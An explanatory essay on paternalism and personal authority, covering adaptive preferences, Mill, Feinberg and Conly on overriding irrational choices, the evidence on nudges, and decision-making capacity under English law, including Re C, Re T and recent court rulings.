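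Not every change of this kind is suspicious. A farm worker who is reluctant to move to the city may come to like it, perhaps because he has learned what city life offers or because he has resigned himself to it. Elster suggests considering what would happen if he went back to the farm. If he had only resigned himself to the city, his old preference would probably return, but he would usually keep anything he had learned. The test is imperfect because addictions can also be hard to reverse. A person may also change their wants on purpose, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Elster says that people who do this usually learn to value what they have, while people with adaptive preferences tend to belittle what they lack.

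Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, applies the idea to poor women in India. One of them, Jayamma, worked at a brick kiln, where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She did not protest, because she thought this was how things were. Nussbaum concludes that we cannot measure justice by how satisfied people are. She would ask instead whether Jayamma has certain central capabilities, such as the ability to live in good health and seek work on equal terms with others.

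This conclusion protects Jayamma from an employer who says that she is happy with her wages. But outsiders could use the same reasoning to ignore whatever she says. She would then have worse options than other people and less say in how to improve them. An outsider may also mistake a sensible compromise for a distorted preference. If Jayamma would lose her job for complaining, she can keep quiet without believing that the pay is fair.

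Serene Khader tries to avoid this risk by redefining adaptive preferences. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks these preferences are bad because they fail to lead to flourishing lives, and that having them does not show a lack of autonomy. She treats oppressed people as agents who make reasonable choices from poor options, and criticizes Nussbaum and other Western feminists for portraying women as mere victims of their cultures. On her view, a development worker who thinks a woman's preference is bad for her should discuss it with her before deciding what would help.

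Khader still needs an account of flourishing, and people disagree about that too. A nun who fasts and a woman who eats less than her husband because she thinks men deserve more may be equally hungry. To say that only the second woman's preference is a problem, we need to know more about why each eats so little, and they are the best people to ask.

We can often improve someone's options without first deciding which of their preferences are genuine. If the kiln offered Jayamma equal pay and she took it, her choice would be better evidence of what she wanted than her earlier silence. Her contentment might be a worse guide. Elster discusses a study that found American soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in branches where promotion was more common. He suggests that better prospects may have freed the soldiers from adaptive preferences, though those prospects may also have raised their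 hopes too high. Similarly, Jayamma might start to complain about her job only after it had improved.

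## Does irrationality justify overriding a person's choices?

Suppose the friend tells the gambler that past spins of a roulette wheel don't affect the next one. He nods, then bets the rent on red anyway. She may be right that the bet is bad for him by his own standards, but she still needs a reason to think that his personal authority leaves her free to take his wallet, or the government free to close the casino.

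### Mill's case for leaving people alone

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. He added, "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Under this principle, the friend may argue and plead, but she may not take the wallet.

Part of Mill's case concerns knowledge. Sunstein, as quoted in Law & Liberty's *Fat, Stupid and in Debt*, takes Mill to mean that nobody can judge a person's good as well as that person can. In a review of Sarah Conly's book *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin points out that Mill said only that each person cares most about his own well-being and knows his own feelings and circumstances best. That may be true of the gambler, who knows how much he enjoys an evening at the table even if he is wrong about the odds.

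Mill also thought that choosing is part of living well. People who plan their own lives have to observe, judge and exercise self-control, and someone steered along a good path by others would do none of this. A person's way of life can therefore be best for him simply "because it is his own mode". Evidence of bias weakens this argument much less than it weakens the argument from knowledge, since people who practise making decisions will make some bad ones.

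Mill allowed exceptions. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely dangerous, we may only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. A gambler chasing his losses might well be too excited to think properly, so Mill's exceptions could cover a lot of ordinary behaviour.

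### Feinberg's line

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed these exceptions into a theory. Soft paternalism allows interference only with choices that are uninformed or not voluntary, while hard paternalism also allows interference with informed, voluntary ones. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism as a basis for criminal law and rejected hard paternalism. *Mill versus Paternalism*, an essay by Richard Arneson, says that a rule like soft paternalism severely weakens Mill's ban on paternalism, which Mill meant to be absolute.

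Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* lists what can make a choice less than fully voluntary on Feinberg's account. The person may be under duress, be mistaken about a relevant fact, be too emotional to think clearly, reason badly, or not consider the choice carefully. Few choices are free of all these faults, so Feinberg required only that a choice be voluntary enough, and he required more voluntariness when the possible harm was larger or harder to reverse. We might let a man make a careless $5 bet but stop him from betting his house just as carelessly.

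For a soft paternalist, the prospect of later regret is not a reason to override a voluntary choice. Arneson imagines young people who start smoking because it suits their image of themselves. They know that older smokers usually wish they had never started, but they care more about style than health. If their choice is voluntary enough now, a soft paternalist must let them smoke.

The evidence of bias challenges this line, because bad reasoning is one of the faults on Feinberg's list and ordinary adults often reason badly. In *A Restriction Maybe, But Is It Paternalism?*, Trout argues that biases can make even a competent adult's choices less than voluntary, so a law that corrects for them may not go against the person's will. For example, someone might want both a pastry every morning and more money in retirement. A law that made him save the pastry money would frustrate one desire and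 serve the other. Trout would allow an intervention if the person would have chosen differently with full information, including information about his own biases.

Many important choices might fail this test. People often start restaurants because they are too optimistic. If optimism makes their choice involuntary, a soft paternalist could stop them, and could stop almost anyone else who takes a risk. Feinberg could avoid this by saying that ordinary bias still leaves a choice voluntary enough. But then we need some other reason to respect the restaurant owner's choice, since he did not reason well.

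Feinberg's other reason was that a rash person's life "belongs to him and to no one else". People can own their lives, as they own their cars, without being good at running them. Arneson replies that we don't have to respect any right whatever the consequences. A seat belt law takes away very little of drivers' control over their lives, while a government that decided every important question by one religion's rules would take away nearly all of people's control. Arneson thinks it is fanatical to refuse to interfere when a person stands to gain a great deal and would lose very little control.

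This seems right, but it doesn't depend on irrationality. A seat belt would protect a driver with perfect judgment just as well. Bias makes people more likely to harm themselves, which gives us more occasions to help them, but the case for seat-belt laws rests mainly on how much good they do and how little they burden drivers.

### Conly's argument

Conly, a philosopher at Bowdoin College in Maine, thinks we should stop looking for a line between choices we may override and choices we may not. Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, defends laws that force people to do what is good for them. Her argument has roughly five premises:

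1. The main reason to let people make their own choices is that they are good at working out how to get what they want.
2. In many situations they are bad at it, in predictable ways. They want to be healthy and solvent, but they smoke, overeat and borrow too much.
3. Education and incentives do not cure enough of these failures.
4. Taking away an option sometimes brings people closer to their own goals than leaving it open.
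5. Autonomy is not valuable enough to make up for what people lose through their mistakes.

She concludes that the government may take away an option when doing so would bring people more benefits than costs.

Conly begins with a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If he doesn't believe her warning, she will grab his arm, and hardly anyone would object. She thinks many other situations are essentially the same. But the man wants nothing that antifreeze could give him, whereas a smoker usually does want the cigarette. To show that smoking is also a mistake, Conly has to show that smokers want something else more.

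Conly has some good evidence for the third premise. Since 2008, New York City has made fast-food restaurants display calorie counts. In a study she cites, 57% of customers noticed the counts and 9% said they affected what they ordered, but their receipts showed no change. The evidence is weaker for smoking, since Conly admits that education and high prices have reduced it.

The first and fifth premises are harder to defend. Dworkin agrees with Conly that people are often bad at choosing means to their ends, but he thinks she treats liberty as one good among many, to be traded against health or money. On his reading of Mill, deciding how to live is central to a person's worth, so a state should respect liberty even when it could produce more happiness by restricting it. Dworkin would not let people make every bad choice, but he thinks the debate is partly about what kind of people we should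 want to be, which experiments on bias cannot settle.

### Should the government ban cigarettes?

Conly proposes four tests for a coercive law:

1. **It must serve people's own long-term goals.** She can't understand why anyone collects licence plates, but that is no reason to stop them.
2. **It must work.** A ban on cupcakes would be foolish if people ate layer cake instead.
3. **Its benefits must exceed its costs.** These include psychological costs, such as the frustration of doing without something.
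4. **It must be the most efficient way to reach the goal.** Coercion need not be a last resort, since people might prefer a ban to constant nagging.

New York's ban on artificial trans fats in restaurants is easy to justify. Trans fats increase the risk of heart disease, and nobody seems to miss them, because other fats taste just as good. The city first spent a year trying to persuade restaurants to stop using them, but half still used them. After the ban, fewer than 2% did.

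Cigarettes are a harder case. On the first test, Conly argues that smoking threatens health and long life, which almost everyone wants, and that most smokers try to quit. She later told her critics that she would withdraw her opposition if smokers turned out to really prefer smoking to being healthy. Some do seem to prefer it. A reviewer for the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian organisation, smoked for 35 years, enjoyed every cigarette and quit only because of illness. A ban would treat him the same as someone who has been trying to stop for years.

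On the second test, the worry is that a ban would create a black market, as Prohibition did for alcohol. Conly replies that drinkers thought Prohibition was pointless because alcohol had not harmed them, whereas everyone knows that cigarettes are dangerous. But South Africa banned tobacco sales for almost five months in 2020 as part of its response to COVID-19, and many smokers kept buying cigarettes. In an online survey by Filby, van der Zee and van Walbeek (2022), about 9% of smokers had quit, but more than 90% of the rest had bought cigarettes during the ban, at much higher prices. The survey was not a random sample, and a permanent ban might stop more young people from starting, but knowing that cigarettes are dangerous did not stop people from buying them illegally.

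On the third test, Conly thinks that much of the pleasure of smoking is relief from a craving that smoking itself creates. It feels wonderful when a heavy person gets off your foot, she says, but nobody looks for people to stand on their feet. She accepts that a ban would hurt people who are already addicted, some of whom would gain little because their health is beyond repair. People who never start would feel no craving, so a ban that applied only to future generations would avoid most of this suffering.

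Any ban would also need penalties, and Dworkin finds these hard to justify. We punish reckless drivers because they endanger other people, but a smoker who breaks a law meant to protect him has mainly endangered himself. Conly would penalize manufacturers and importers instead of smokers. Dworkin thinks this is better, but a manufacturer could still ask why he should go to jail for selling people something they want, and the state would have to answer that his customers are bad at making decisions.

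Conly's case has become weaker on the fourth test. She wrote that about 20% of American adults still smoked, and that even a fall to 10% was "not even on the horizon" with milder methods. By 2022, the rate had fallen to 11.6% without a national ban, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That still left almost 29 million smokers, and Conly thought even 10% would be too high. But milder methods were working much better than she expected, which makes it harder to show that a ban would be more efficient.

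### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

Conly says she criticises only people's means, not their ends, because she would have no standard for judging ends. She finds climbing Everest much stranger than watching videos of puppies all afternoon, but she doesn't think her preference is more objective than a climber's.

Means and ends are hard to separate when people have several goals. Jonathan Pugh objects that Conly could respect everything a person values and still impose her own view of how much each thing matters. A smoker may value both health and smoking, and we can call his choice a mistake only if we know how he weighs them. Dworkin lists people who put something else ahead of their health, including cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility and the American judge Robert Jackson, who went on working after hearing that doing so would shorten his life.

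Conly replies that she considers how much people like things. She doesn't want to ban fried food or whisky, because many people seem to enjoy them enough to accept the risks. She would limit portion sizes, because people tend to eat whatever they are given and seem just as happy with less. Anyone who wanted more chips could go back to the counter. This is a good answer for chips, because people could show that they wanted more by going back, but a ban on cigarettes would give smokers no similar way to show how much they want to smoke.

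Nir Eyal points out a similar problem with time, which is that a person is not biased merely because he now values something he will value less later. Conly answers that people who are irritated by a seat belt still want, at that moment, to get home alive, so they have misjudged what serves their present desires. This answer works for seat belts, but not for young smokers who care more about style than about their health at sixty.

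Asking what a perfectly rational person would choose does not solve the problem either, as the difficulties with "true preferences" suggest. *Paternalism, respect and dialogue* (Kim, 2023) discusses professional boxers in Chicago, who know that the business exploits them but stay in it. Suppose an ideally rational version of a boxer did not know how much he enjoyed boxing or how well he tolerated pain. He might want boxing banned to protect himself from brain damage, or kept legal in case he loved it. Kim argues that the answer depends on how we rank safety against having more options, and that rationality alone does not provide a ranking.

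### Does paternalism insult people?

Even when a paternalist is right about what is good for someone, that person may feel insulted. Kim imagines a man who decides that advertising has fooled his old friend into joining an expensive yoga centre and cancels her membership without asking her. She might later agree that she is better off without it and still resent what he did.

Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong have both tried to explain this resentment. Shiffrin thinks a paternalist takes over a decision that properly belongs to someone else, because he trusts his own judgment more than theirs. Quong starts from Rawls's idea that citizens are equals partly because they can form and pursue their own view of a good life. He argues that a paternalist treats an adult as unable to do this, at least for the moment, and so denies that the adult is an equal. Quong thinks there is always a strong reason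 not to treat adults this way, though other reasons may outweigh it.

Conly replies that judging someone's abilities accurately is not disrespectful. She says that everyone has the biases that justify paternalistic laws, so these laws do not divide people into superiors and inferiors. Dworkin, who criticises much of her book, agrees that paternalism need not be insulting or disrespectful.

They seem to be right that Quong draws his conclusion too quickly. I can think you have made a mistake without thinking that you lack the ability to run your life, just as a teacher can correct a pupil's sum without thinking that the pupil can't add. And if equal status doesn't depend on reasoning equally well, thinking poorly of someone's reasoning doesn't deny their equal status. Someone who accepts Carter's idea of opacity respect might still object to a state that acts on such opinions, but a law based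 on weaknesses that everyone shares doesn't require officials to assess anyone in particular.

Laws that single people out are different because they could lower those people's social standing, even though they would not change their moral status. In 2010, New York City asked the federal government to stop people from buying soda with food stamps, which helped about 1.7 million poor residents pay for groceries. Conly, who favours much tougher measures elsewhere, saw a problem with this one. When a government bans a dangerous food dye for everyone, people conclude that the dye is bad, but when it restricts soda only for people on food stamps, they may draw conclusions about the people instead.

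People may also have a complaint unrelated to insult. On Jonathan Parry's account, as summarised in LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), we have a right to control how others use our good, much as we have a right to control how they use our bodies or property. If I borrow your car without permission, you can object even if I think you are an excellent driver. Likewise, the woman at the yoga centre can complain that her friend had no right to manage her welfare, whatever he thought of her intelligence. This account fits her resentment better than Quong's does, but we still need to know how strong the right is, and Arneson's seat-belt example suggests that it can sometimes be overridden.

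### Is it more respectful to argue?

Kim thinks both sides of this debate misunderstand respect. A government that forces boxers out of the ring because ideally rational people would leave it is imposing its own values on them. But a government that accepts whatever the boxers say, without trying to understand their reasons, isn't taking them seriously either. It is going along with them as we would with a small child, instead of arguing with them as we would with an equal.

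Kim concludes that policymakers should try to reach a shared understanding with citizens through dialogue instead of coercing them unilaterally. Kim calls this paternalism too, because policymakers start a conversation that citizens didn't request, for their own good. But Kim argues that, unlike coercion, it is compatible with respecting citizens as equals.

Kim's argument against coercion is more convincing than the claim that Mill and his followers fail to respect people. We can argue with someone as an equal and still leave the decision to him, and Mill expressly allowed us to reason with people and try to persuade them. Dialogue also might not end in agreement. If a boxer understands every objection and still wants to fight, somebody has to decide whether he may, and Kim accepts that people have a basic right to act against their own interests. Talking to boxers first would at least make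 a government less likely to mistake an unusual preference for an error.

### Do nudges work?

Sunstein and Thaler hope to use nudges to help people without coercing them or relying on argument. A nudge changes how people encounter their options, but it doesn't forbid anything or make any option much more expensive. An employer might enrol workers in a pension scheme automatically and let them opt out, or a school might put the healthiest food at eye level. In an example from The New York Review of Books, anyone who orders a soda gets a medium cup unless they insist on a large one.

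According to Reason's *A Paternalist Worries About Paternalism*, Sunstein agrees with Conly that people have biases that lead them to make choices they regret, but he worries about what would happen if we asked the government to protect us from ourselves. Conly objects to nudges because they manipulate people instead of reasoning with them, and still let people smoke.

Researchers disagree about how much nudges achieve. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve, the average nudged person did better than about 67% of people who were not nudged. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so averages of published studies tend to be too high. When Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in the same data, the estimate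 fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. An effect of 0.04 would put the average nudged person ahead of only about 52% of the others. The results varied a lot, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does almost nothing.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem by obtaining the results of every trial that two large American "nudge units" had run for government agencies, published or not. The 126 trials covered 23 million people.

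| | Average increase in the desired behaviour | Increase relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in academic journals | 8.7 percentage points | 33.4% |
| Trials by the nudge units | 1.4 percentage points | 8.0% |

They estimated that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the gap. An increase of 1.4 percentage points means 14 more people in every thousand did what the government wanted. That may well justify the cost of rewording a letter, but it won't solve a problem like obesity.

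Automatic enrolment has a much bigger effect at first, but some of it disappears. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American pension plans and accounted for workers who changed jobs or withdrew their savings. It found that automatic enrolment raised saving by only about 0.6% of income in the long run.

These results support Conly's view that gentle methods often achieve little, but they do not show that coercion would achieve more without unacceptable harms. Even experts greatly overestimated what nudges could do, which is a reason to be careful about trusting them with stronger powers.

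### Do regulators reason any better?

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman make this a general argument against paternalism in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020). They argue that regulators have biases of their own and don't know enough to correct people's mistakes.

Suppose a packet of cigarettes does $10 worth of harm to a smoker's future health, by his own calm estimate, but he counts only $7 of it in the shop. A tax of $3 would exactly correct for his bias. But another smoker might count the whole $10, so the tax would charge him for a mistake he isn't making. A third might count only $4 and need a tax of $6. A fourth might have the same bias as the first but already control it by never buying more than one packet a week, in which case the tax might make him smoke less than he really wants to. Biases can also cancel out, as when someone who neglects the future also exaggerates the dangers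 of smoking. A regulator would need to know all this about millions of people to set the right taxes, and a ban in effect imposes the same enormous tax on all of them.

This is a serious objection to precise corrections, but regulators need to know much less about people when a law takes away something they care little about. New York could restrict trans fats without knowing how each diner weighed pleasure against health, because hardly anyone wanted trans fats for their own sake. Leaving people alone also has drawbacks, so a regulator who is unsure which policy is best may still be able to find one that is better than doing nothing.

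As for bias, the Future of Freedom Foundation's reviewer doubts that people who decide badly for themselves will decide much better for others. Conly answers that government officials can judge more objectively because they are not the ones facing the temptation.

She is right about some biases. An official doesn't feel the smoker's craving, and has time to check the figures and ask colleagues. Asking colleagues may help, since groups do much better than individuals on the card task. But officials can still be overconfident, and a single dramatic accident can frighten a committee as easily as it frightens anyone else. Officials may also care more about their careers than about strangers' health, and most of their mistakes don't harm them personally. Whether regulators judge better than everyone else therefore depends on the decision, and on whether anyone checks the results and can repeal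 a law that fails.

Conly's own views show why that matters. In her book, she concluded that people's love of soda seemed to outweigh the harm to their health. In her reply to critics, she wrote that this conclusion might be wrong in light of newer information about sugar.

Many casinos let people sign up in advance for a list of customers whom staff will turn away. This way of protecting the gambler requires much less of regulators, because nobody but the gambler has to decide whether the thrill of roulette is worth the money. Kim would not call it paternalism, because the gambler has asked for it, as Ulysses asked his crew to tie him to the mast. But it doesn't protect a gambler who never signs up, perhaps because he still believes that red is due.

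## When does poor reasoning cost someone the legal right to decide?

A gambler who never signs up for the casino's list can still lose his personal authority if he has a stroke or becomes seriously confused, because other people might then gain the legal power to manage his money or choose his medical treatment. The ability to reason varies by degree, but a surgeon needs a yes-or-no answer about whether a patient can consent. The legal test is whether the patient has decision-making capacity, the ability to make the particular decision at hand. Someone else decides for a patient who lacks capacity, but a patient who has it may refuse even an operation that would save his life.

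### How the test works in England and Wales

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that people have capacity, so the gambler doesn't have to prove that he can manage his money. Anyone who thinks he can't has to show that this is more likely than not, and must first take all practicable steps to help him decide. The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Commentary on Sections* suggests finding a place where the person feels comfortable, or asking an expert to help him express his views. Nobody may treat him as incapable merely because his decision is unwise.

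A person lacks capacity only if he cannot do at least one of four things:

- understand the relevant information, including the likely consequences of each option
- retain it, if only for a short time
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision by any means

The inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which may be temporary. A diagnosis is not enough by itself, and neither is a person's age or appearance.

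A healthy man who bets his rent money on red because he thinks red is due therefore keeps the legal right to decide how to spend that money, even if he never understands the explanation of his mistake. The Act is more permissive here than soft paternalism, which could treat bad reasoning alone as a reason to interfere. If he had a gambling disorder, a court would have to decide whether the disorder prevented him from using what he knew about the odds.

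The test covers one decision at a time. A woman with dementia may be able to choose her lunch and her visitors but not to sell her house, and she may be able to make a decision in the morning that she can't make at night. This fits the evidence that someone who reasons badly about one thing may reason well about another. For each decision, though, a person either has the right to decide or doesn't. Someone who only just passes the test has the same right as someone who passes easily, as with Rawls's range property.

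### Four abilities

Grisso and Appelbaum (1995), in *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, measured four abilities that American courts have used to judge whether patients can decide about treatment. These abilities overlap with those on the English list.

| Ability | What the patient must do | Nearest part of the English test |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasp what the doctor has explained | Understand and retain |
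| Appreciation | Accept that it applies to their own case | Not listed separately |
| Reasoning | Compare the options and their consequences | Use or weigh |
| Expressing a choice | State a decision | Communicate |

The main difference is appreciation. A patient might explain that untreated gangrene can kill, yet insist that his own black toes are only dirty. The English test does not list appreciation, so a court would have to call this a failure to understand or weigh the information. Northern Ireland's test does list it, as the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) notes. Testing appreciation is risky because a patient who doubts that a drug will help him may be right. The American researchers therefore gave low marks for doubting a treatment only to patients who held rigidly to their doubts, for example by still rejecting the treatment when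 an interviewer asked them to imagine that their reason for doubting it no longer applied.

The study compared 75 hospital patients with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease. It also included 249 people from the community who had none of these illnesses, each matched to a patient by age, sex, race, education and occupation. Participants heard about an illness and its treatments, explained the information in their own words, and recommended a treatment to an imaginary patient. The researchers set the pass marks for understanding and reasoning so low that fewer than 5% of any community group would fail.

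| | Schizophrenia | Depression | Heart disease | Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired understanding | 28% | 5% | 7% | 2% |
| Impaired appreciation | 23% | 12% | 2% | Not tested |
| Impaired reasoning | 24% | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| Impaired on at least one | 52% | 24% | 12% | 4% |

Hardly anyone in any group had trouble stating a choice. About three-quarters of the patients with schizophrenia passed any given test, so the diagnosis alone is a poor reason to deny someone the right to decide. But about half failed at least one test, which is too many to ignore. The true failure rates are probably higher, because doctors kept some of the most disturbed patients out of the study.

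Repeating the information one piece at a time also helped, raising the average understanding score among patients with schizophrenia from 4.7 to 6.2 out of 10. This supports the duty in English law to help people decide before judging that they can't, though a minority of very ill patients gained little.

These figures are not rates of legal incapacity, because the pass marks show how a person compares with other people, while a court has to judge whether the person can make a particular decision.

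### The man who kept his foot

English judges were developing a test of this kind before Parliament wrote one. Their best-known case is *Re C*, decided in October 1993 and reported in 1994. C was a 68-year-old with paranoid schizophrenia who had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. The Conversation's *Meet the man who gave you the right to say no* reports that one of his delusions was that he was "a great doctor".

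In September 1993 C developed gangrene in his foot. A surgeon gave him at most a 15% chance of survival unless his leg was amputated below the knee. *The Right to Choose* (1994) quotes him as saying he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". He agreed to a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, and the immediate danger passed. But the hospital refused to promise that it would never amputate, so he asked the High Court to forbid it.

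The doctors disagreed about whether C could decide. His own psychiatrist was sure he could not. The judge, Mr Justice Thorpe, discounted her opinion partly because nobody had told her that the smaller operation had reduced the risk. He thought her belief that C was about to die had influenced her view of his capacity. The surgeon said many of his patients had refused amputations, and that he would not operate without C's consent. An outside psychiatrist thought C's illness had reduced his capacity but not destroyed it. C had delusions of persecution, but they did not seem to extend to his foot, and the psychiatrist found no sign that he blamed his doctors for the gangrene.

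According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1993), Thorpe divided the decision into three stages: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it to reach a choice. He held that C had managed all three and granted the injunction.

Belief was the doubtful stage. The outside psychiatrist thought that C could take in the information but did not really believe it and could not evaluate it. He could not tell whether C's confidence that he would live came from his illness, ordinary conviction or both. Thorpe was satisfied that C believed the information "in his own way", which seems to relax the test. C's optimism was not absurd, however, since the worst danger had passed by the hearing and amputation itself carried a 15% risk of death.

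C later moved to a hostel and kept both legs until he died. His survival doesn't prove that the judge was right, since a patient without capacity can also make a choice that turns out well. *The Right to Choose* found that the ruling was unusual, because in every other English case of this kind since 1989 the court had concluded that the patient could not decide. This is partly to be expected, since such cases reach court only when someone has a serious reason to doubt the patient's capacity.

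### Should riskier choices require more ability?

Thorpe relied on *Re T*, a 1992 case in which Lord Donaldson told doctors to consider whether a patient's capacity had fallen below the level needed for "a refusal of that importance". Philosophers call this a sliding scale. In the 1980s, the American ethicist James Drane proposed one with three levels. A patient offered a safe, effective treatment needs only to know roughly what is happening and go along with it. If the treatment is riskier or less certain to work, she must understand the options. If her choice is very dangerous and looks irrational to doctors and the public, she must appreciate its consequences and give reasons for it.

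The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a similar scale in *Deciding for Others*. A capacity test can wrongly override people who are able to decide for themselves, or wrongly leave people who aren't to suffer the consequences of their choices. The second mistake is worse when the choice would do more harm, so Buchanan and Brock think the standard should rise with the potential harm. Feinberg similarly called for a higher standard of voluntariness when the possible harm was greater.

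Oddly, a patient can then have the capacity to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Suppose a patient with a dangerous infection scores 5 out of 10 for decision-making ability. Accepting antibiotics is safe and requires a 3, but refusing them could kill her and requires a 7. Critics object that asking for her consent is then a formality, and that the scale lets assessors punish disagreement. A doctor who thinks a refusal is foolish can raise the required score until the patient fails, although under the Act an unwise decision is not proof of incapacity. Drane's strictest level seems especially open to abuse, since it applies to choices that other people find irrational.

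There is some evidence for this worry. Grisso and Appelbaum report that doctors mostly question patients' competence when patients turn down treatment. About 7% of psychiatric inpatients refuse, while a far larger share of patients with schizophrenia did badly on the tests. This means many people with impaired judgment agree to treatment without anyone checking whether they understand it. In *Re T* itself, the court overrode the refusal of a woman who had no mental illness and had turned down a blood transfusion under the influence of her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. She may not have known that she might die without one. *The Right to Choose* defends the result morally but suggests that, legally, the court favoured paternalism over autonomy in a borderline case.

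Buchanan and Brock can reply that little harm results if we wrongly let a patient decide and she accepts good treatment. That is true, but this reasoning makes "capacity" partly a measure of how much harm we are willing to let her risk. When she refuses and we overrule her, it would be more honest to say that we are doing so even though she is able to decide.

We could instead assess people more carefully when the stakes are higher. A doctor might spend five minutes on a patient who refuses a flu jab and several days on one who refuses an amputation, but apply the same standard to both. Dangerous decisions also often involve more information. Under the Act, someone who refuses an amputation has to understand that she may die, because that is a foreseeable consequence. But more dangerous decisions are not always harder to understand, since "You will die tonight without this drug" is much simpler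 than a pension plan.

### What a person loses by failing the test

When someone lacks capacity, her authority over the decision passes to other people. It may go to an attorney she chose earlier, a court-appointed deputy, or doctors and carers who reasonably believe that she can't decide. They must act in her best interests, and the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires them to consider her wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and whether a less restrictive option would work as well. Her interests matter as much as they did before the assessment. If she has a toothache, for example, her dentist must still treat it for her sake.

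The difference mattered for Mr B, a 73-year-old who, like C, refused to have his foot amputated. The Court of Protection's *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015) states that capable adults may refuse treatment "regardless of the wisdom or consequences of the decision". But the judge found that Mr B was not capable of making this decision, because he had only a limited understanding of the information and couldn't weigh it.

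Mr B still kept his foot, because the judge ruled that forced surgery was not in his best interests. University Hospital Southampton explains that he had opposed amputation for a year and that the judge regarded his wishes and religious beliefs as integral to him. Doctors would have had to sedate him to operate. According to Stowe Family Law's *Court refuses lifesaving amputation for 73 year-old* (2015), the judge also feared that the missing foot would be "a continual reminder that his wishes were not respected". C's refusal was final because he had the authority to decide, whereas Mr B's was only evidence of what was good for him, though it was strong enough to prevent the surgery.

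A patient's objection isn't always strong enough to prevent treatment. Mills & Reeve's *Court of Protection authorises lifesaving amputation in a best interests case* (2026) describes a 46-year-old woman with schizophrenia and diabetes who had severe gangrene in her fingers and toes. She opposed surgery and asked for a delay, but the court allowed the doctors to operate.

### Should there be a capacity test at all?

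The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a 2006 United Nations treaty, is meant to secure for disabled people the human rights that everyone else has, according to Human Rights Watch's *A Radical Transformation for Disability Rights* (2026). Article 12 gives them legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the treaty concluded that states may not take this right away because someone makes decisions poorly. It objected that capacity tests are applied to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that they rely on the assumption that assessors can measure the inner workings of someone's mind. Carter's case for opacity respect rests on a similar discomfort, but he would still check whether people meet a minimum.

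The committee wants people to be supported in making their own decisions, instead of having substitutes decide for them. A friend might explain a bank letter to a woman in simple words, or a carer who understands her gestures might interpret them for a doctor, but she would make the decision. If serious efforts fail to establish what she wants, others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not their own view of her best interests.

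The charge of discrimination has some force against the English test, because the test exposes disabled people to a risk that others don't face. If two men misjudge the odds at roulette in exactly the same way and can't follow any explanation, but only one has schizophrenia that affects his thinking, only he can lose legal control of his money. The requirement about the mind or brain protects healthy people who reason badly. Parliament could remove it and test everyone's abilities alike, but some healthy people would then fail, as 4% of the community group did in the American study, and many more might fail if assessors included problems about probability.

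Defenders of capacity tests reply that support sometimes isn't enough. A man who is unconscious after a car crash can't decide anything, and whoever interprets his will is deciding for him. The committee's rule would still change the basis for that decision from what is good for the man to what he would want, though the Act already takes his wishes into account.

Conflicting wishes are a harder problem for the committee. Suppose a woman who has always wanted to live becomes delirious from an infection and keeps pulling out her drip. Her friends may say that her real will is to live. But if they trust her old wishes over her present ones because she is now confused, they are judging her capacity, even if they don't call it that. Supporters can also take over the decisions they are meant to support. The mother's role in *Re T* shows how hard it can be to tell help from pressure.

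Not every government has accepted the committee's view. The Irish Times' *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when 'necessary', UN told* (2026) reports that Ireland will keep its formal reservation to the treaty. England and Wales still use the four-part test, along with the duty to support people's decisions. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, the 'support principle' and assisted dying* (2026) explains that a bill to allow assisted dying for terminally ill adults refers directly to the Act, so the duty would apply there too. If the bill passes, a dying person with a learning disability would be entitled to help in deciding whether to end her life.

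### Can someone without capacity still consent?

On 2 June 2026 the UK Supreme Court made the line between having and lacking capacity less absolute. Under its 2014 *Cheshire West* ruling, people who lacked the capacity to choose where to live counted as deprived of their liberty if carers supervised and controlled them continuously and they were not free to leave. It didn't matter whether they were happy there. That status gave them legal safeguards, including the right to a quick court review of their confinement.

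The UK Supreme Court has unanimously overruled that decision. People who lack capacity in domestic law may give or withhold "valid consent" to their confinement if they are aware enough of their living arrangements to know and communicate whether they are happy with them. Where there is serious doubt, nobody should infer consent. Courts must also consider factors such as how normal the setting is and what the restrictions are for. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to the definition of deprivation of liberty* (2026) applied the ruling across the UK immediately. By November, lower courts were applying it in a growing number of cases, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Post-AGNI case tracker* (2026).

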